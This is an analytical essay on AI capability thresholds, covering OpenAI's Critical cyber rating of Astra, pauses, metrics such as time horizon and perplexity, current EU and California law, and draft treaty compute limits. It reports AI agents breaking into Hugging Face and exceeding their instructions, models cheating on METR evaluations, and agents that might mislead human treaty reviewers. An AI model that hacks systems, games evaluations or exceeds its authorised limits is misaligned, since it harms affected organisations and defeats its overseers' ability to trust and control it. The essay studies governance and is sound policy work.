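### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it passes either of two tests. It passes the first if it can create working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It passes the second if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened (well-protected) targets, given only a general goal. If a model passes either test, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

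In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several safety experts thought the models had already crossed the Critical line, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In an August statement, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The agents had plainly carried out a real attack, but it was debatable whether their target was "hardened" and their strategy "novel", so the same published wording could support placing the models above or below the Critical line.

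The August statement also announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra met the threshold. The evidence it described supports different parts of the test:

| Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A perfect score on a test called ExploitBench | Ability to attack known flaws |
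| Results on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component | Similar ability with less risk that the model had seen the answers; it also used two unknown flaws |
| A complete attack on a hardened browser | Ability to find unknown flaws and take over the host computer |
| A series of flaws in a hardened operating system | Ability to turn an ordinary account into full control |

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not match the threshold word for word. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. Experts led the last two assessments, and the announcement gives no details of how much they helped. In its summary of the threshold, OpenAI also loosens "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". Here the looser reading led to more caution, since the company placed Astra in its highest risk category without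 waiting for evidence that it met every part of the threshold.

The consequences were less strict than "halt further development" suggests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, including some for Astra, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's safety work in this period to both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, but restarted a large one on 28 August. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that the new safeguards were good enough for release.

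OpenAI can argue that it complied, because the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and the company decides when it has done so. But the formal finding did not itself stop the work. Much of the pause was already over when OpenAI announced that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. The September announcement still used the two cyber tests from April 2025 but dropped "tool-augmented" from the first.

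OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first Critical model and the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. In tests with prompts designed to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

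The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no number for "sufficiently". If each forbidden request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten requests would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defenses, such as monitoring and account restrictions. Still, the refusal rate alone is not enough to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

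In November OpenAI rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical and released it to vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In practice, "Critical" now seems to mean that OpenAI restricts access to a model's most dangerous functions. The powerful states discussed earlier also gave vague treaty terms a meaning through their own conduct, but other governments, as parties to the treaty, could dispute that meaning.

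Outsiders also disagree with OpenAI about who does this work at the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### Pauses that no capability threshold required

Later in the autumn, OpenAI showed more restraint without declaring that a model had crossed a new capability threshold. In September it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. It then held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" in Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. This bar is much vaguer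 than the Critical cyber threshold, but OpenAI used it to delay a release that no capability threshold had prevented.

Anthropic's record in 2026 also shows that a company's conduct can differ from its written promises. In February it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Later that year it delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch's coverage.

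A weakness of voluntary pauses is that competitors cannot count on them. OpenAI complained that its pause was costly and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Its framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm this, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are more demanding than a treaty's "extraordinary events" clause, but OpenAI again decides whether it has met them.

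### Numbers that depend on how people measure

The critique of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold proposes replacing it with a numerical one. Developers would halt when an independent body found that a model's time horizon had reached two months. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time.

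In 2026 METR reported three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figures differ in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. METR did not consider the figures robust.

Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon of new models doubles every four months. The three scores then give very different dates for reaching the proposed line:

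| Time horizon now (hours) | Doublings needed to reach 340 hours | Time until the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 4.9 | About 20 months |
| 71 | 2.3 | About 9 months |
| More than 270 | At most 0.3 | Little more than a month at most |

No scoring method is obviously correct, because a model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can do the task but may have shown a different and more worrying ability. Two governments could therefore accept the two-month limit and disagree by more than a year about when a developer would reach it. The drafters of the 150-kiloton limit had a similar problem with seismic readings, but they knew that each bomb had one true yield, whereas a model's time horizon depends partly on what the testers decide to count.

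OpenAI proposed another measure on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before they crossed each limit. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the limits would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. The formula is

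perplexity = 2^(−(1/*N*) × Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of pieces into which the developer divides a text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to piece *i* before seeing it. Lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4.

According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, so they predict it equally well. If one company divides the passage into 20 pieces, its model's perplexity is 2^(40/20), or 4. If the other divides it into 25 pieces, its model's perplexity is 2^(40/25), or about 3. Regulators could correct for this by measuring prediction per character, but they would also have to choose the test text and keep it out of the training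 data.

Perplexity is also an incomplete proxy for capability. Pachocki concedes that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without a better score. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot check them. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. For the first limit, OpenAI wants to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. "Reliably" would also need a definition, and that definition may matter more than the perplexity score.

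### Numbers and standards in current law

Current laws use exact numbers mainly to define which developers or models they cover, and leave most decisions about dangerous capabilities to companies and regulators.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations to train it. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the pieces of text it is trained on, and then by six. With 15 trillion pieces of text, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold, while a model with 400 billion parameters would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

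A developer whose model crosses the line does not have to stop, but it must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the line as subject to the same duties. The number therefore determines which developers must initially assess their models, while what they must do about the results depends on standards.

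The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, deals with capabilities more directly. Signatories must write criteria for when they would consider a risk acceptable. These normally include measurable levels of risk based on a model's capabilities, and at least one must be a level that the model has not yet reached. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must not go ahead with the model. The code lets each company propose its own thresholds, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office.

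California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act lets large developers decide how capable a model must be before they have to add safeguards, and requires them to publish a framework that describes these thresholds. The law does set numerical thresholds for which developers it covers and how much harm counts as catastrophic. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the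 control of its developer or user.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. The company still uses its Preparedness Framework to define and manage the most serious risks, so that framework's terms now matter for its legal duties.

The California law gives such terms legal force, because a large developer that fails to follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A court might then have to interpret a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize", as courts already interpret "due care". But the law lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

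## Drafting capability thresholds for an AI agreement

If governments wrote an AI treaty, they would have to agree on a limit themselves instead of leaving most thresholds to companies. They would also have to decide who may change the limit, how to detect breaches and when the limit expires.

Three proposals are detailed enough to compare. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a similar agreement that shares much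 of the book's wording. Finke assumes a limit like theirs and asks how such an agreement should end.

| | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training a model | 10²⁴ calculations | 10²⁴ calculations | A cap on compute, with no number |
| Who may change it | A majority of a 15-member council | The United States and China together | The parties, on terms that a new organization proposes |
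| How others find a breach | Monitored chips, informants, inspections by majority vote | Monitored chips, informants, inspections if both powers agree | Left to other work on verification |
| How it ends | No end date; 12 months' notice to leave | No end date; 12 months' notice to leave | After 5 years, unless extended by 2; 4 months' notice to leave |

### Where the drafts are precise

The two full drafts give only a vague definition of what they aim to prevent, but they set exact limits on training compute as a proxy. Both define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no inspector could test safely. The parties will therefore assume that a developer aims to create superintelligence if it trains a model above the compute limits without permission. This means an accuser has to prove only that the developer exceeded the limits,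 not what it intended to build.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. They describe many of their numbers as guesses. In an August 2025 talk, Aaron Scher said the largest group of AI chips that anyone could own without monitoring would be the equivalent of eight H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Both written drafts allow 16, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

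The chip limit supports the training limits. Developers need no permission for training that uses fewer than 10²² calculations, which 16 H100s would take about a week to perform. The same chips would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Larger groups of chips must be in declared buildings that inspectors can visit.

The drafts differ more in who decides. The book's council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and it votes if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. In the MIRI version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and either can veto a change, so each could also block a surprise inspection of its own territory. The two countries would still have inspectors at declared sites and their own intelligence agencies, but surprise inspections matter most at secret sites.

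Both drafts let the head of the technical staff change the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the staff discovered that models trained with 10²⁴ calculations had become dangerous and lowered the limit to 10²³, one veto in the MIRI version would restore the old limit on day 31. A deadlock would therefore favor the looser rule, which conflicts with the agreement's cautious purpose.

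The drafts differ on whether a training run can go ahead when officials have not responded. Under the book's treaty, a developer who reports a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ may start if the agency has not answered within 30 days, though the agency can extend its review repeatedly. Scher and colleagues require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so the run cannot go ahead without a response.

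### How the limits would end

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and there is an established consensus that the methods work. Both conditions are standards, and the drafters leave the details open.

Finke concentrates on this problem. A good condition for relaxing the limits should be accurate, so that it is met only when AI development has become safe enough, and easy to verify. These aims conflict. Anyone can verify that five years have passed, but AI development may still be unsafe by then, and companies could spend the last year preparing to expand. A long period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

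A technical test can mislead too. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test requests. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the private test would have done so too early.

Finke would impose the limits at once and give a new organization five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would take effect only if the parties accepted them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let the agreement end. This would give a government that wants to resume development a reason to reject every proposal and refuse the extension.

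The notice periods for withdrawal also reflect different concerns. The MIRI draft gives a departing state a year to surrender or disable its large groups of chips under supervision. Finke worries more about a country outside the agreement catching up, and recommends four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data center has taken roughly that long.

### The drift of a fixed compute limit

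Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that a dangerous ability now takes 10²⁶ calculations, the number in California's law, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, it takes

10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ

If an ability first takes 10²⁶ calculations and the compute needed falls threefold a year, it takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, it takes about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years, which is below the limit in the two full drafts.

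| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Years until it falls below 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 |

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached similar ability with different amounts of compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year. The median was about 10, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because it had so little data.

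Several estimates are close to three, but they are not all independent. Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which other papers also cite. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reached about 3.5 with a different method, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. But it estimated the effect of compute from only two families of models.

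The rate may also depend on the limit itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many measured gains came from larger training runs, because some improvements save much more compute at large scale than at small scale. If so, a treaty that kept training runs small might slow the drift, and a calculation based on past rates would overestimate it.

The council could keep lowering the limit, but the lower limits would soon affect ordinary users. If efficiency triples every year, the number of chips a group can contain without being monitored must fall from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. A rule written for data centers would then cover a person with a single H100. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one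 consumer chip.

For this reason, both full drafts also ban research that makes AI development more efficient. Scher and colleagues note that progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A scheduled review could easily come too late after such a jump. But a research ban is much harder to verify than a chip limit, since a few people with ordinary computers might break it. Scher calls this one of the plan's weak points in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025).

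### One red line in three versions

Self-improving AI is a harder subject for drafters than large training runs, because no agreed unit measures it. The following versions are illustrations, and so are their numbers. A standard could read:

> No party shall allow AI systems to make substantial improvements to AI systems without meaningful human control.

A numerical rule could limit the research that AI agents do without supervision:

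> No party shall allow a developer's AI agents to use more than 10²³ calculations in any 30 days on AI research, not counting experiments that a person has individually approved.

A third version could keep the text of the standard and add a technical annex:

- If agents exceed the numerical limit, the parties presume a breach unless the developer can show that people had meaningful control.
- Any party may refer a case below the limit to a named committee of 15 experts, which decides by a two-thirds vote within 14 days.
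- The committee reviews the number every six months. If it cannot agree on a new one, the number halves.
- If the committee cannot decide a case, the developer must stop the work for 90 days and may then resume.

Suppose a company's AI agents run 400 experiments in 30 days to find better ways to train its next model. They use 6 × 10²² calculations in total. Each week an engineer reads a two-page summary and approves about 100 experiments at once. The agents find a method that cuts the compute needed for training by 30 percent.

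Under the standard, governments could argue about both halves of the sentence. If the compute needed normally falls threefold a year, a saving of 30 percent represents about four months of progress, and the agents achieved it in one month. Critics would call this substantial. The company might reply that its human researchers have found equally large savings. It would also point out that an engineer approved every experiment, and critics would answer that nobody can control 100 experiments by reading two pages. Without a body to settle the dispute, each government would keep its own answer.

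Under the numerical rule, the company clearly complied because its agents used fewer than 10²³ calculations, however important their discovery was. Another company whose agents used twice as many would be in breach even if they discovered nothing. That company could easily avoid a breach by having an engineer approve each experiment separately. At 30 seconds each, 400 approvals would take three hours and 20 minutes.

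With the annex, the company's use of compute creates no presumption of breach, but another party could refer the case to the committee. The committee might decide that one approval cannot cover 100 experiments and add a maximum of 20 per approval to the annex. Other companies would then know the limit. In the earlier worked example, such a trusted body more than doubled the chance of a response under a vague line.

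The defaults need as much care as the number. Halving the limit every six months would match a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency. If the real gain is threefold, each deadlock makes the rule stricter, so states that want a stricter rule have a reason to block agreement. If the limit stayed the same during a deadlock, states that want a looser rule would have a reason to block agreement instead. The 90-day stop could also be misused. A company that can save 30 percent each month would forgo a nearly threefold improvement during the stop, so its rivals might persuade their governments to refer weak cases.

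The same case would be simpler under the book's treaty, which restricts any research that improves the methods used to create advanced models, regardless of who approved it or whether people or AI systems did the work. This makes the rule clear but also very broad, so it would cover many human researchers too.

Even there, the training limits leave unclear what counts as one run. If the experiments counted as 400 separate training runs, they would average 1.5 × 10²⁰ calculations each, far below the reporting level of 10²². If they counted as one run, the total would be six times that level. Both full drafts count "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which developers try many training settings, as a training run, but neither defines "large-scale", so an exact limit can still depend on a vague definition of a run.

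### Where the comparison with weapons fails

In his talk, Scher uses past treaties to show that governments have regulated dangerous technology before, but he lists several ways AI differs from the technologies those treaties covered. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most advanced AI. A more capable model is usually more useful as well as more dangerous, whereas a nuclear weapon has a plainly dangerous purpose. Most people already regard nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as dangerous.

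More money is also at stake in AI. Scher compares the market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's $4 trillion stock value. The comparison is loose because one figure measures sales and the other the price of a company. He estimates that the difference between the industries is very roughly 30-fold.

Governments could bind private AI companies as they have bound private chemical companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private factories, and the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply. But AI companies would have more reason to lobby against a strict compute limit, because it would stop them from training the models they most want to sell, while most chemical companies could keep selling their main products under the convention.

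Negotiators have drawn workable lines on missile range and explosive yield, which are continuous, as AI capability is. A greater difference is when the measurement can be made. A state can test a missile and destroy it if its range is too long. A developer has to train a model before testing it, and by then the dangerous model exists. If someone has released its weights publicly, no government can recall every copy. Scher and colleagues accept this for the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10²⁴ calculations by mid-2025, and limit only their further training.

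The approach that succeeded under the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, where states declared their weapons and then destroyed them under inspection, therefore does not carry over to AI models. It works better for chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Late compliance is also more serious than it was with chemical weapons, because a country that stopped training a year late could not undo that year's training.

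An AI agreement would also have to be revised faster than arms-control treaties have been. Adding Novichok agents to the chemical schedules took 27 months from the Salisbury attack. In that time, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall about 12-fold at the threefold yearly rate and about 56-fold at the sixfold rate. In the five years between two NPT review conferences, it would fall at least 243-fold. An AI agreement would need a body that can act within weeks, as the emergency powers in both full drafts allow.

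Other arms-control lessons apply better to AI. The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit suggests that drafters should settle how to measure compute when they choose the threshold. The two full drafts partly do this. Chips can calculate with numbers of different precision, so a developer might claim that its calculations were smaller than standard ones. The drafts require it to report either the total number of calculations or the standard equivalent, whichever is higher. The chemical convention's combination of a broad ban, exact lists and a voting body also applies well, because a fixed list misses new technology.

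Whether states would cheat depends on whether they believe they could control a superintelligence. Scher argues that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy its owner along with everyone else, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage. Governments that agreed with Scher would have less reason to cheat than the Cold War rivals did. But a government that thought it could control a superintelligence, and that its rivals could not, would have a very strong reason to build one secretly.

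### Objections to a flexible agreement

A technical body may be unable to decide. Suppose that each council member independently has a 70 percent chance of supporting a necessary change. The change would pass 49 percent of the time if two members must both agree, as on MIRI's council, and about 95 percent of the time if a majority of 15 is enough, as on the book's council. But eight members of the book's council could outvote the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, and either might then ignore the decision or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues give both countries a veto because no agreement would be viable without them.

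Companies or governments may also capture the body. Few people understand how to train the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of leading AI companies at about 5,000, and the critical group probably numbers in the hundreds. A regulator would have to hire many of its experts from among the current or former employees of the companies it regulates. Rules on financial interests and published reasons for decisions would help, but they would not create more experts. The United States or China could also put pressure on MIRI's version of the body by withholding money, since only council members would fund it. Unpaid American contributions have similarly weakened the OPCW.

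Flexible annexes raise a problem of consent, because a committee can change what a treaty requires after governments have ratified it. In the MIRI draft, the council can even amend the treaty itself by consensus, so two governments could rewrite the obligations of every other party. The book's treaty can be amended only if every party accepts the change or, when the council recommends it, if no party rejects it within 90 days. But its staff and council could still change which research is illegal, and national law would punish researchers who broke the new rule.

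Drafters could reduce this problem by limiting the size of such changes in the main text. For example, a committee might be free to lower a compute limit by up to a factor of ten but need the parties' approval to go further. If efficiency tripled every year, that authority would last about two years. States would know the largest cut they were agreeing to, and they would have to renew their consent fairly often.

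The opposite objection is that governments should not spend years designing committees when a rough line would be enough. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where nobody knows how far away the edge is. Scher and colleagues add that waiting makes a later agreement harder, because chips spread and states may build secret facilities. The drift calculation supports them, because each year of delay makes a compute limit less able to catch dangerous training.

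But governments still have to accept the limit, even if it is a rough one. Developers had already used more than 10²⁴ of compute for many models in 2025, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for an agreement with that limit did not yet exist. A higher limit would be easier to accept but would allow more dangerous training. The organizers of the Global Call avoided this choice by not naming a limit.

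A rough line is easiest to justify when it is temporary. Finke compares the proposed agreement with the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, in which governments promised research and left binding limits for later. Ozone loss was slow enough for the limits to wait. With AI, governments could adopt a rough compute limit immediately and negotiate a better one while the first is in force.

### AI agents that follow treaties

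Governments may increasingly use AI agents to carry out their policies, and those agents could break treaties. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes that states build their agents to follow instructions except when an action would violate a designated treaty. An agent built to serve its government but not to obey the law might breach a treaty without orders because doing so would help that government. Other states could not easily tell whether an official had ordered the breach. The article also cites research in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

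If states could prove that their agents would refuse, they might accept less intrusive inspections. But each state would have to show that all of its relevant agents had this restriction and that it kept no unrestricted copies. Checking this could be as intrusive as the inspections it was meant to replace.

Such agents could also apply much longer treaties than diplomats usually write. Drafters might set separate duties for a single military base or data center, or write rules that take effect only if engineers develop a certain technology. The agents would make detailed rules easier to apply, but diplomats would still have to negotiate them. The article acknowledges that a longer text can also contain more ambiguities and contradictions.

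Vague terms would cause more trouble. Two governments could train their agents to read "meaningful human control" differently, and each could claim that its agents followed the treaty. Agents that relied on different language versions of the treaty might also disagree, as governments did over "other gases" and "similaires" in the Geneva Protocol. A very capable agent might defend a convenient reading so skilfully that human reviewers could not find the flaw, and its written reasoning might not show how it reached its conclusion. The article therefore recommends that independent human experts keep the final authority over interpretation, and it describes today's agents as probably too unreliable for the whole scheme.

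The company's 400 experiments show how much the wording would matter. Agents that followed the numerical rule could count their calculations and stop at 10²³. Under the standard, they would have to judge whether people had meaningful control over them. With the annex, they could stop when they were unsure and ask the committee, though they might send it more questions than 15 people could answer. The article covers only agents that states deploy, so the company's government would first have to require it to build its agents to comply.
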